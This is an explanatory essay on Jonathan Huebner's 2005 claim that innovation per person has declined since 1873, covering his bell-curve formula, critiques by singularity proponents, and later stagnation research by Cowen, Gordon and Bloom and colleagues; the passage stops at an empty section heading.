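# Jonathan Huebner's claim of declining innovation in the debates over the singularity, economic stagnation and AI

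## What Huebner's 2005 paper measured and predicted

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that worldwide innovation per person peaked in 1873 and has fallen ever since. In his seven-page paper *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), published in the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*, he also estimated that technology had already come about 85% of the way to a limit. His claim contradicted most futurists of the time, who held that technology was advancing exponentially. Some of them expected a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by self-improving AI, becomes too fast to predict or control. The economist Tyler Cowen later drew on Huebner's claim in a book about the slow growth of American living standards. The underlying question, whether new technology is getting harder to develop, now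 matters to forecasts of what AI can do for research.

Huebner worked on navigation technology at the Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, a US Navy weapons centre, but he did the innovation study independently, without institutional support. Journalists made it sound like a Pentagon finding. Adler (2005) introduced him in the New Scientist article *Entering a dark age of innovation* as a physicist at "the Pentagon's Naval Air Warfare Center", and Bailey (2005) described him similarly in *Creative Accounting*, an article for Reason magazine.

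### The test and the data

Huebner defines the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments per year divided by the world population. He compares two ways this rate could change over the centuries. If technology has no limit, or one too distant to matter, each new technology widens the base from which people develop the next, and the rate rises exponentially. If there is a nearer limit, the rate follows a bell curve. It starts near zero at the dawn of civilisation, peaks when half of all possible technology exists, and falls back towards zero as less remains to be developed.

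The limit Huebner has in mind is the economic limit of technology, meaning all the technology that is worth its cost to develop. He expects the world to reach it before any physical limit, such as the one that makes a perpetual motion machine impossible. A canal across the continental United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, is physically possible but would cost more than it is worth.

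Patterns other than Huebner's two curves are possible. A century-long fall in the rate is hard to reconcile with exponential growth, but the rate could fall and then level off, or fall for reasons unrelated to a limit. Huebner names several such influences (war, education, economic cycles, raw materials, forms of government) and treats them as disturbances to the underlying curve.

Huebner took his count of developments from Bunch and Hellemans's *The history of science and technology* (2004), a one-volume chronology that runs from the first stone tools to the first robot surgery. He counted 8,583 events in it and used the 7,198 from 1453 onward, the year after the book's medieval period ends. The entries include scientific discoveries, in subjects such as archaeology and biology, as well as technologies. Huebner concedes that any choice of important events is subjective, but he argues that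 a list is still useful if its compilers apply the same standard throughout. Critics soon attacked that premise.

The number of events, averaged over decades and divided by world population, rises unevenly to a high point around 1845, dips during both world wars, and declines through the twentieth century, despite more schooling and the arrival of the computer. The famous date of 1873 is the peak of the smooth curve that Huebner fitted to the events, a generation after the highest decade in the data.

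Huebner's second series is the number of patents the US Patent Office issued to US residents each year, divided by the US population. It does not depend on a compiler's judgment. It also avoids a weakness he acknowledges in the world figure, whose denominator includes many people in poor, fast-growing countries that contribute little to new technology. The patent rate peaked in 1916, at 410 per million people according to Computerworld. The table in the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), a later edition of Huebner's source, implies about 41,900 patents to US residents in 1916 and about 43,200 in 1985, by which time the population had more than doubled.

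Huebner judged that this series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential, though he noted an upswing in the 1990s. That upswing continued. *U.S. Granted Patents*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 133,593 invention patents of US origin in 2013 and 167,115 in 2019, or roughly 423 and 509 per million residents. Both rates are well above the 1916 peak. A 2019 patent may represent less invention than a 1916 patent, but the same doubt applies to the decades when the series was falling. The patent record no longer has the bell shape that Huebner cited, so his case now depends on the list of events.

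### The formula, worked for four years

Huebner started from an ordinary bell curve and bent it to allow for a growing population. He assumed that more people make the bell taller and narrower, presumably because they work through the available technology sooner. His fitted formula is

$$r = k_1 P^{k_2} \exp\left\{-k_3\left[P^{k_2}(t-1832)\right]^2\right\}$$

where $r$ is the number of events per year per billion people, $t$ is the year and $P$ is the world population in billions. A least-squares fit to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 gave him $k_1 = 15.11$, $k_2 = 0.3078$ and $k_3 = 0.00001732$.

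The constant $k_1$ sets the height of the curve, so that in a world of one billion people the rate would peak at 15.11. The factor $P^{k_2}$ raises that height weakly as population grows, by about 24% for each doubling. The exponential term gives the curve its bell shape. It equals one in 1832 and shrinks for years before or after that, at a pace that $k_3$ controls. Because $P^{k_2}$ also appears inside the exponential, a larger population narrows the bell. Its standard deviation is about 170 years for one billion people and 96 years for 6.4 billion. For about four decades after 1832, the height factor grew faster than the exponential term shrank, so the curve peaks in 1873.

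The U.S. Census Bureau's table of historical estimates includes the population series Huebner used, which gives 1.2 billion people in 1850 and 1.625 billion in 1900, so 1.4 billion is a fair value for 1873, for example. Raised to the power 0.3078, that is 1.109, which makes the height factor 15.11 × 1.109, or 16.8. The year 1873 is 41 years past the centre. Multiplying 41 by 1.109, squaring the result and multiplying by $k_3$ gives 0.036, so the bell term is 0.965 and the rate is about 16 events per billion people. By 2004 the height factor has grown to 26.8, but the bell term has dropped to a fifth, and the rate is 5.4.

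| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 2024 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 23 |

Huebner printed the curve without a table, so these values are calculated from the published formula. They vary a little with the population estimate. FRED's *Population, Total for World* lists 6.49 billion people in 2004 and 8.14 billion in 2024, which would make the last two rates 5.3 and 2.8.

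Between 1873 and 2004, the rate of innovation per head fell by two thirds, but the total number of innovations per year rose by about half. Huebner's claim is therefore consistent with his statement that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. His formula implies that the yearly total has also been falling, but only since about 1980.

The year 2024 drew the most attention. In that year the curve drops below three events per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages, and Adler built an article around this "dark ages point". Adler also gave the current rate as seven, which is the curve's value for the mid-1990s. Huebner told Adler that he was "certainly not predicting that the dark ages will reoccur in 2024". The totals support this. Around the year 1000 the world had some 265 million people, who would have produced less than one event a year at three events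 per billion. The formula gives 23 for 2024. Huebner also cautioned in the paper that he meant to show how fast the rate was falling, not to date any particular level precisely.

### How the curve becomes "85% of the limit"

Multiplying the rate by the population gives events per year, and adding up those events over all time gives a finite total. Huebner takes this total as the economic limit of technology. The level of technology in any year is the share of the total that has accumulated by then. The formula yields about 8,600 events, of which about 7,300 fall before the end of 2004, which gives the 85% figure. The remaining 1,300 or so events arrive ever more slowly, so the level reaches 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

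The 7,300 is close to a count of events that happened, but the 1,300 comes entirely from the assumption that the decline mirrors the rise, after adjusting for population. No observation before 2004 could confirm that assumption, so the 85% depends on the chosen curve. If the rate had settled at its 2004 value and the population had stopped growing, 34 events a year would have continued indefinitely, and there would be no finite total from which to calculate a percentage. If the rate declined more slowly than the bell curve allows, the world would be much further from the limit.

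The accumulated level of technology gave Huebner little evidence of a limit, because growth with a limit and growth without one would have produced similar totals by the time he wrote. He fitted an exponential, growing at about 0.7% a year, to the accumulated level between 1453 and 1873 and extended it forward. For 2004, the exponential gives 90% of the supposed limit and the bell curve gives 85%. The gap is wider by 2038, when the exponential gives 114% and the bell curve 95%. The evidence for a limit therefore has to come from the falling rate of innovation per head. Huebner judged the shape of that rate by eye and reported no statistic for how well either kind of curve fits it.

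Population also enters the formula in an odd way. For any constant population, the formula gives the same total number of events per billion people over all time, about 6,400. Two billion people would thus have an economic limit twice as high as one billion, so Huebner's limit depends on how many people there will be as well as on what is left to invent. A larger market might well make more technologies worth developing, but Huebner does not argue this.

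### Per head, per researcher, and why Huebner called the estimate conservative

Huebner thought he had, if anything, understated the decline, partly because he divided innovations by population. Dividing by any quantity that grew faster would produce a steeper fall, and he tried world income per head. From 1900 to 2000 it grew 9.62-fold, while population grew 3.77-fold, so dividing by income makes the century's decline 2.55 times larger. Dividing by education spending would probably also make the decline steeper. In the United States, this spending rose 6.12-fold per person between the school years 1949–50 and 2001–02, while the population grew 1.9-fold. These figures support the idea that richer and better-schooled people ought to innovate more. But innovations divided by average income are hard to interpret, because the measure no longer includes the number of people.

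His other reason is that recent entries in the chronology include more improvements to existing technology and fewer fundamental novelties. His example is the space shuttle, whose missions account for 37 entries in Bunch and Hellemans's book from 1981 to 2003. The shuttle's first flight demonstrated something new, but counting the later ones could mean counting the same innovation many times. The example is fair, but 37 entries are only about 4% of the events that the formula gives for those years, and Huebner did not check how many other entries he would have to remove, from recent or earlier decades.

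Huebner did not measure innovations per person trying to innovate, which would bear most directly on whether innovation has become harder. Innovation per head can fall because each researcher achieves less, or because researchers become a smaller share of the world population. Theodore Modis, a physicist and futurologist, took up the second possibility in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005). In the United States, that share rose sharply. The economist Benjamin Jones, in a passage reproduced in *Scientific stagnation*, a set of notes on diminishing returns to research, estimates that the number of American knowledge-producing workers grew about 19-fold over the twentieth century, while productivity grew about sixfold. Each worker in 2000 was therefore adding roughly 30% as much to productivity as one in 1900.

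Innovation can appear to rise or fall over the same set of events, depending on the denominator. By Huebner's formula, total innovation rose by about 40% between 1900 and 2000, but innovation per head fell by about 60%. If the world's researchers had multiplied as fast as America's knowledge workers, innovation per researcher would have fallen by more than 90%. The total is the relevant figure for how quickly the world changes, and the figure per researcher is relevant to what another thousand scientists would achieve. Huebner's rate per head measures neither of these directly.

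### An economic limit or a limit of the brain

Huebner's preferred explanation for the decline is that the worthwhile technologies are running out. He compared technology, in conversation with Adler, to a tree whose trunk and major branches are fields such as transportation and energy. He said people are now filling in the twigs and leaves, and "My feeling is we've discovered most of the major branches". The event list could hardly establish this, since it covers only past developments and not fields that are still undiscovered.

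He also allows that plenty of worthwhile technology may remain and that the human brain may have reached its limit instead. People now receive far more information than they can process, so giving them more does not make them more inventive. Either explanation would produce the same falling curve, so Huebner's data cannot distinguish between them. Better minds would only exhaust worthwhile technology sooner if it is running out, but the decline could reverse if the brain is the obstacle. Huebner lists inventions that might reverse it: tools that filter and prioritise information, improvements to the brain's capacity, a genetically engineered and highly intelligent organism, and artificial intelligence.

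## The dispute with believers in a singularity, from 2005 on

Some of the futurists who answered Huebner expected far more of artificial intelligence than he did. Adler, who collected their reactions for New Scientist in July 2005, spoke to John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a think tank, and to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher. Smart expected a singularity between 2040 and 2080. Kurzweil had proposed the law of accelerating returns, which claims that technological progress grows exponentially because each advance speeds the next. A century of declining innovation is hard to reconcile with that law, but Kurzweil and Huebner were largely measuring different things.

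### Whether the list of events is arbitrary

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner had used "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events", and that arbitrary measures give meaningless results. But Kurzweil could hardly object to using lists of events in principle, because he has plotted milestones from 15 sources himself to argue that major changes arrive ever faster.

In 2012 Michael Woodley, who studies human intelligence, checked whether Huebner's list was arbitrary by comparing it with one drawn up for another purpose. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, he found that Huebner's figures correlate at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, a book that uses reference works to rate achievements in the arts and sciences. *Scientific stagnation* notes that Murray also found science was most productive, per head of population, in the late 1800s. A different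 compiler would therefore probably have put the peak at about the same time.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the decline. Murray stopped at 1950 to avoid overrating recent work, and about 70% of the fall in Huebner's fitted curve between 1873 and 2004 comes after that year. Historians may also share blind spots, so their lists could agree and still be wrong.

Eric Drexler, whose ideas helped to start the field of nanotechnology, proposed tracking capabilities, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of data channels and the cost of computation, instead of listing events. This avoids relying on a compiler's judgment about which events to count, but someone still has to choose the capabilities, and the answer depends on that choice. Drexler said that some capabilities had followed exponential trends and some had not. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, for example,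 while airliners fly at about the same speed as in the 1960s. Even a perfect exponential trend would not show that innovation is as easy as it used to be, because the effort behind it may have kept rising.

Drexler also expected nanotechnology to break through Huebner's limit, with desktop machines that build products atom by atom. He saw no physical or economic obstacle to them, only many years of research. Twenty-one years later, nobody sells such a machine. This does not refute his forecast, because he gave no date, but a forecast about future technology is not evidence about the rate of innovation up to 2005.

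### Innovation that historians do not notice

Smart accepted Huebner's finding but disputed what it meant. In his view, innovation is passing from people to machines, and people no longer recognise it as innovation. For example, he said, computers do much of the work of designing a modern car, organising its supply chain and automating its production, in steps too small and abstract for anyone to call inventions. Bailey added that the automobile may count as one major innovation, but a Model T and a Toyota Prius use very different technologies.

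Kurzweil later gave a more striking example in a reply to Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). A standard production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about one minute. Faster processors made the calculation about 1,000 times quicker, and better algorithms made it another 43,000 times quicker. This happened within the period Huebner studied, but a historian would find few events to list in a long run of software refinements.

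Huebner replied to Smart that it does not matter whether an innovation comes from humans or machines. If the people who chronicle technology do not notice an advance, he said, "then it is probably a minor event".

Huebner is right about the machines, because he counts developments regardless of who or what produced them. A drug designed by a computer would qualify like any other. His claim about noticing is harder to defend. If "important" means "noticed by historians", then anything historians left out was unimportant by definition, and no omission can count against the index. Huebner's "probably" allows for exceptions, which keeps his answer from being circular, but he gave no evidence that exceptions are rare. His own complaint about the space shuttle entries suggests they may not be, since historians who record minor events because they are conspicuous may well miss major events that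 are less conspicuous.

Smart's objection can also explain the decline only if the hidden share of innovation has grown. Nineteenth-century mechanics made a great many small, anonymous improvements to steam engines and looms, and chronologies leave out most of those too. Huebner's rate fell by two thirds between 1873 and 2004, so if the true rate had stayed level, historians would now be missing two out of every three developments that they would have recorded in 1873. They would have to be missing far more if the true rate had risen exponentially. Smart offered Adler no estimate of how much the hidden share had grown, and said of machine innovation that "we're not measuring that very well".

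A fair test needs a measure of importance that does not depend on what historians notice. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, built one from the text of patents. They rate a patent as important if its wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that it started something others took up. Kelly and colleagues report that their indices, which run from 1840 to 2010, show several waves of innovation and strongly predict productivity. A single bell curve would not produce several waves, although a slow decline could lie underneath them. The method also covers only what people patent, so it would miss much of the routine computation that Smart had in mind.

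Smart suggested a different explanation in a review of Huebner's paper, which users of the discussion site MetaFilter were already debating in June 2005. He thought innovation by humans might level off as incomes rise, as population growth does. People who have enough housing and transport turn to social life, status, entertainment and self-esteem, where progress is hard to measure. The decline would then be partly real, but caused by weaker demand for new technology rather than a shortage of things to invent. This explanation could be partly compatible with Huebner's economic limit, because whether an invention is worth its cost depends on what people want. One MetaFilter user doubted the premise and expected people to keep inventing new needs.

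### Patents per head since 1999

By 2005 Huebner's American patent series was rising, contrary to his claim of decline. According to Bailey, patents per head had halved between 1915 and 1985, then recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. Smart calculated that they had since reached 95% of the peak, and wondered why Huebner's graph had no point later than the average for 1990–1999. Huebner probably stopped there because he plotted averages for whole decades, and the 1990s were the last complete one. Smart also used different Patent Office tables from Huebner's, so part of the rise from 75% to 95% may come from the change of source.

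The recovery went on in any case, and by 2019 the rate for US residents was 24% above its 1916 record.

News reports can make the growth look much larger by including foreign inventors. Sherwood News' *The innovation acceleration* gives 352,000 US patents for 2020, about twice the number US residents received in 2019. The trend may have turned since then. The economist Dean Baker reported a 9% drop in US patents in 2025 and linked it to cuts to research funding and tighter visa rules. If the drop was in patents granted, those policies can explain little of it. The Patent Office usually takes a year or more to examine an application, so most of the inventions would predate the policies.

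More patents per head do not necessarily mean more invention per head. Companies can file several patents on one product, or file them mainly as protection against lawsuits, and the Adam Smith Institute points out that patent law changed a great deal over the period. The figures do not support Kurzweil either. A believer in accelerating returns would have expected a much steeper rise than 24% in 103 years, which is about 0.2% a year, and the rate was below its starting level for most of that time.

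### Modis and the S-curve

Modis took a position between Huebner and Kurzweil. He told Adler that the world was "presently at the peak of its rate of change", with as much change ahead of it as behind. He based this on the S-curve, or logistic curve, which describes growth towards a ceiling. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \alpha X\left(1-\frac{X}{M}\right)$$

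Here $X$ is the level reached so far, $M$ is the ceiling and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. While $X$ is small, the term in brackets is close to one and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when $X$ is half of $M$, then slows as gradually as it sped up.

Modis's and Huebner's forecasts have much the same shape, although Adler contrasted Modis's long, slow decline with Huebner's expectation that innovation would plummet. Huebner also assumed that the decline would mirror the rise, after an adjustment for population. The main difference is that Modis placed the world 50% of the way along the curve and Huebner placed it 85% of the way. Modis also did not divide by population, so the two forecasts describe different quantities. By Huebner's formula, the total number of events per year peaked only about 25 years before Modis's date.

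In his 2012 chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Modis used the S-curve to argue against Kurzweil. An S-curve and an exponential start out together, but by the time the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is 15% higher than the S-curve, a gap that he thinks most people would find significant. He then argued that a process which has completed less than about 10% of its growth is too small to affect society seriously. His examples were US oil production, the number of transistors on a chip, and world population, each of which began to have a large impact at between 7% and 13% of its ceiling. He concluded that any trend now transforming society should have at most a 14-fold increase left, which is too little for a singularity.

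Computing fits this rule poorly. Kurzweil replied that the proper measure is calculations per second per constant dollar, and that this had improved several billion times since he was an undergraduate. Computers already mattered to governments and large companies in the 1960s, when by Modis's rule they should have been close to their ceiling. Kurzweil agrees that each way of building computers follows an S-curve. But when vacuum tubes reached their limit, transistors took over, and integrated circuits followed, so the overall trend stayed exponential. Modis had already argued that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets an ultimate limit, but he puts it trillions of times above the current level. They disagree about how far away the ceiling is, and a curve fitted to early data gives a poor estimate of that. Modis reports an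 uncertainty of up to 75% either way for a population ceiling that he estimated from the first quarter of a curve. He also expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, but by the early 2020s most people there were online.

Kurzweil also replied that GDP, population and car accidents, which Modis had used as examples, have nothing to do with the law of accelerating returns, because the law concerns the capacity and price-performance of information technologies. If so, Huebner's count of events from every field of science and technology does not test the law. Computing could improve exponentially while innovation as a whole slowed down, a combination that *Scientific stagnation* explicitly allows for. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity, narrowed the question further in a comment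 on the same chapter. For him the singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so the question is how much computation and software that takes, and a slowdown in aviation or chemistry would not prevent it.

Modis's count of milestones is a more direct challenge to Kurzweil. He listed 28 turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and noted that they had come at ever shorter intervals. If that pattern continued exponentially, the year 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. In 2012 he wrote that such events were already overdue. In 2021 he reported that the exponential trend implied five milestones in the previous 20 years, but there had been none comparable to the internet, DNA, the transistor or nuclear energy. His count predates the AI systems of the following years, which a new list would probably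 include. One addition would still leave the count well short of the trend, but the result depends on which developments the compiler considers comparable to the transistor, and their importance can take decades to become clear.

Modis published his first papers on milestones in 2002 and 2003, before Huebner's paper, and did not cite Huebner in his 2012 chapter. His work is therefore separate evidence for a slowdown, although it too rests on a subjective list of important events.

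### How the claim changed in retelling

Many people read Huebner's claim in summaries of a sentence or two, which could easily omit that he divided innovations by population. Harper's left this out in *A Pentagon physicist announced that humanity's rate of technological innovation peaked*, and without it the claim is false even by Huebner's own figures. The New Statesman (2006) kept the phrase "per head of population". Kurzweil's website published a summary of Adler's article that included the objections from Kurzweil and Drexler but omitted Smart's partial agreement, Modis's middle position and Huebner's answer.

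Some later mistakes are small. IndustryWeek's *The End of Innovation?* (2011) called the paper "seminal" and misdated it to 2004. It also quoted the abstract's reference to "lists of events", though Huebner's analysis uses only one list.

Some online accounts of the singularity make a more serious error, crediting Huebner with showing that patents per thousand technical workers peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. The paper contains no such series. Huebner divided patents by the whole US population, although his argument needed evidence of a decline per person trying to invent.

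## Cowen, Gordon and the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Huebner's claim reached its widest audience in 2011, when the economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the innovation graph in *The Great Stagnation*, a short bestseller on the slow growth of American living standards since about 1973. Cowen argued that the United States had used up most of its "low-hanging fruit", or easy sources of growth, and he used the graph to show that important new technology had become rarer. Other economists have since measured how much progress each researcher achieves and found that it is falling steeply. But they used different data, and their results do not imply that technology is near a limit.

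### How much of Cowen's case rests on the graph

According to a Cato Institute review, Cowen began by showing that median family income grew more slowly after 1973 than between 1945 and 1973, and that it would have passed $90,000 by 2011 at the earlier pace. He blamed the loss of three advantages: cheap land, technological breakthroughs (the only one of the three that Huebner's graph covers), and a large supply of bright children with little schooling. The share of young Americans finishing high school rose from 6.4% in 1900 to about 80% in the late 1960s, a gain that a country can make only once.

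Cowen's argument depends mostly on the breakthroughs, though. Peter McCluskey, in a blog review also called *The Great Stagnation* (2018), pointed out that European economies slowed down at about the same time as the American one, so free land in America cannot be the main explanation. McCluskey considered the graph Cowen's main evidence on technology. Wolraich, in *Book Review*, found the rest mostly anecdotal, such as the point that the car, the telephone and the refrigerator changed people's lives but a refrigerator that makes ice cubes did not. Cowen also cited an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that 80% of US growth from 1950 to 1993 came from previously discovered ideas and would be hard to repeat. Without the graph, Cowen would have had that estimate and his examples, but no long-run measure of innovation.

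### A world average and an American slowdown

The economist Kozo Yamamura, reviewing the book for New Left Review in 2013, objected that Cowen had used world innovations divided by world population to explain American growth without justifying it. The objection is serious because more births in Asia do not make American companies less inventive. By Huebner's formula, the rate fell from about 12.7 events per billion people in 1955 to 9.3 in 1980, but the yearly total rose from about 35 to 41. On this index, a fall in the number of new technologies cannot explain an American slowdown that began in 1973.

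A reader of Wolraich's review pointed out that Huebner's paper did include an American series, for patents per head. Wolraich then found it strange that Cowen, whose thesis was about the United States, had not shown it. The series would have supported Cowen's thesis less, because patents per head had already recovered from most of their decline.

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, have since compiled a much larger count of innovations by country. They used language models to pick out 54,079 technological innovations from English Wikipedia and record when and where each one first worked. They stopped at 1999 to give recent inventions time to get an article. Innovations per person have risen steadily in the United States for two centuries. They have stagnated in Britain since the First Industrial Revolution, and they fell in Germany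 and France after the Second World War. Wikipedia's editors may cover recent technology better than old technology, which would exaggerate any rise, but the same bias would apply to Germany and France, where the rate still fell.

The Cato Institute's reviewer doubted that innovations should be divided by population. If the population quadruples and the number of innovations stays constant, everyone can still use each innovation. Buera and colleagues' data support this objection. Japan produced few innovations per head, but its income per head rose about elevenfold between 1950 and 2000 because it could adopt technology from elsewhere. The world's total output of useful ideas should therefore matter more to American growth than the number of ideas per person.

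Yamamura also objected that the graph ignores quality. It gives a nineteenth-century amateur's invention the same weight as a twentieth-century specialist's, and it counts inventions from the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries equally with modern ones, although he thought modern ones had changed human life far more. Huebner, by contrast, was concerned that recent entries included too many minor improvements, such as repeated space shuttle missions. McCluskey replied that Bunch and Hellemans's chronology leaves out backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn, which dates from around 1970. He rated it many orders of magnitude more important than the median twentieth-century entry. Adding it would raise Huebner's count by only one, so the example is mainly an argument against counting every event equally. It also shows that people can take decades to recognize an invention's importance,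 a delay that lowers the count for recent decades more than for earlier ones.

Cowen himself later questioned dividing by population. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, separate total progress from progress per head, and find that totals are mostly doing well while measures per head are slowing. For example, world output was growing by 3% to 4% a year, probably faster than in any earlier century, even as growth per head slowed in rich countries. They apply the same distinction to Huebner's data. The total number of events peaked in the 1960s, about a century after the peak per head, and they write that population growth should not make progress look smaller when it reaches more people than ever. They still think science has slowed in important respects, but they rely mainly on other evidence.

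### Gordon's great inventions and the problem of dates

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, reached a similar conclusion from American productivity figures and the history of particular inventions. In a 2012 paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, and a 2016 book, *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argued that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, the telephone and running water, changed life in ways that cannot be repeated. For example, a city can replace its horses with motor vehicles, or connect its homes to clean water, only once. Computers and the internet, by comparison, produced about a decade of fast productivity growth from the mid-1990s.

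In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Gordon (2014) calculates that real GDP per person grew by 2.0% a year between 1891 and 2007, and predicts much slower growth over the following 25 to 40 years. His forecast depends largely on an ageing population, stalled education, inequality and public debt. It does not require innovation to slow any further, because he thinks the slowdown already happened in the early 1970s. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked that Gordon "moves up a derivative", meaning that he expects living standards to keep rising, but at a lower rate. Huebner's forecast is more extreme, because his curve shows innovation itself falling towards zero.

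Gordon's main measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists often use it as a proxy for technology. The table shows Cowen and Southwood's figures for its growth by period, alongside what Huebner's formula implies for the same years.

| Period | Growth of US total factor productivity per year | Huebner's rate (events per year per billion people) |
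|---|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | well over 2% | 15.1, falling to 13.3 |
| 1948–1973 | about 2% | 13.3, falling to 10.4 |
| 1973–1995 | about 0.5% | 10.4, falling to 6.7 |
| 1995–2004 | at times 2% or more | 6.7, falling to 5.4 |
| After 2008 | well below 1% | below 4.8 |

Huebner's rate of innovation fell by about 30% during the half-century when American productivity grew fastest, and it kept falling when productivity growth revived in the 1990s. Because the rate does not track growth, Cowen could not use it to explain why growth slowed in 1973 and not in 1900.

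A defender of Huebner could reply that inventions take time to spread. Electric power dates from the 1880s but transformed American factories mainly in the 1920s, and a delay of 50 to 100 years would connect a peak in 1873 with fast growth in the mid-twentieth century. This may be partly right, and Gordon traces mid-century growth to inventions made decades earlier. But delays have shortened. According to Cowen and Southwood, countries took an average of 130 years to adopt the spindle, 46 years to adopt the telegraph and 6 years to adopt the internet. If Huebner's defenders can choose any delay, they can match a curve with a single peak to almost any later boom.

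### Growth per researcher

The most influential evidence that innovation has become harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Cowen had used an earlier estimate by Charles Jones, one of the co-authors. The longer working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) credits Cowen with pulling earlier work together and cites Gordon's 2016 book. It does not cite Huebner, although he also concluded that innovation was getting harder.

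Bloom and colleagues start from a simple equation:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \text{research productivity} \times S$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, and $S$ is the number of effective researchers. They calculate $S$ by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree, so that higher salaries do not count as more research. This also gives less weight to less talented researchers, who presumably earn less. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by $S$. Many theories of economic growth assume that it is constant, which would mean that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a steady percentage forever.

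Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern called Moore's law, which amounts to growth of about 35% a year. The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but growth did not speed up, so each was contributing one eighteenth as much to it. The increase in researchers is 8-fold if each company's research spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold under a broader definition of whose spending counts.

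The other cases mostly show the same pattern:

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Cotton yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 21 |
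| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease deaths (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |
| Cancer deaths (all publications) | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 116 |
| Sales of listed companies | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 6 |

For drugs, Bloom and colleagues count approvals, and for diseases they measure the years of life saved per publication or clinical trial. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The decline is not universal, however, because cancer research had become more productive in the decade before 1985. Research productivity for cotton also rises if the measure of research effort includes pesticides and other crop protection.

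For the whole economy, most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. Slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At this rate the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

### What dividing by researchers changes

Huebner's rate of innovation per head depends on what share of the population does research, but Bloom and colleagues' measure does not. In the United States, research effort per head rose about ninefold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so innovation per head could have stayed level while innovation per researcher fell by almost 90%. Buera and colleagues' finding that American innovation per head is rising is therefore consistent with falling research productivity.

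A decline per researcher also does not require a limit to technology. Bloom and colleagues describe it with a model in which research gets harder as technology advances:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha A^{-\beta} S$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\beta$ measures how quickly research gets harder. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates $\beta$ at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. At these values, each doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by about 13%, while each doubling of total factor productivity lowers it by about 90%. Research productivity in chips still falls quickly because density doubles so often.

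If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology in this model grows at that rate divided by $\beta$. Even with a fixed number of researchers, technology would keep improving without limit, though at an ever lower percentage rate. Huebner's bell curve instead adds up to a finite total. Evidence of falling research productivity is compatible with both, so it cannot support his estimate that technology was 85% of the way to its limit.

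### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones offers a reason for the decline that would apply even if there were endless things to invent. In his theory of the "burden of knowledge", researchers must first learn what others have discovered. As knowledge accumulates, they have to study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Specialists then need larger teams to cover the same ground, so each invention takes more people. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) describes this as a problem caused by the success of research.

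The theory makes predictions that can be tested without measuring the rate of innovation. Jones found that inventors were receiving their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing. Cowen and Southwood add that doctorates take longer and that fewer people contribute to several fields. The theory also fits Cowen's remark, quoted by Econlib (2011), that in the nineteenth century innovation "could be done by amateurs", since an amateur then had less to learn, whether or not there was more left to invent.

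But longer training can explain only a small part of the 41-fold fall. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25, and retires at 65, loses an eighth of a career. Specialisation would have to account for most of the fall, and larger teams alone are unlikely to do that. The burden of knowledge resembles Huebner's suggestion that the human brain has reached its limit, but it has more evidence behind it and does not require a fixed limit, since better teaching or tools could reduce the burden.

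### Objections to Bloom and colleagues

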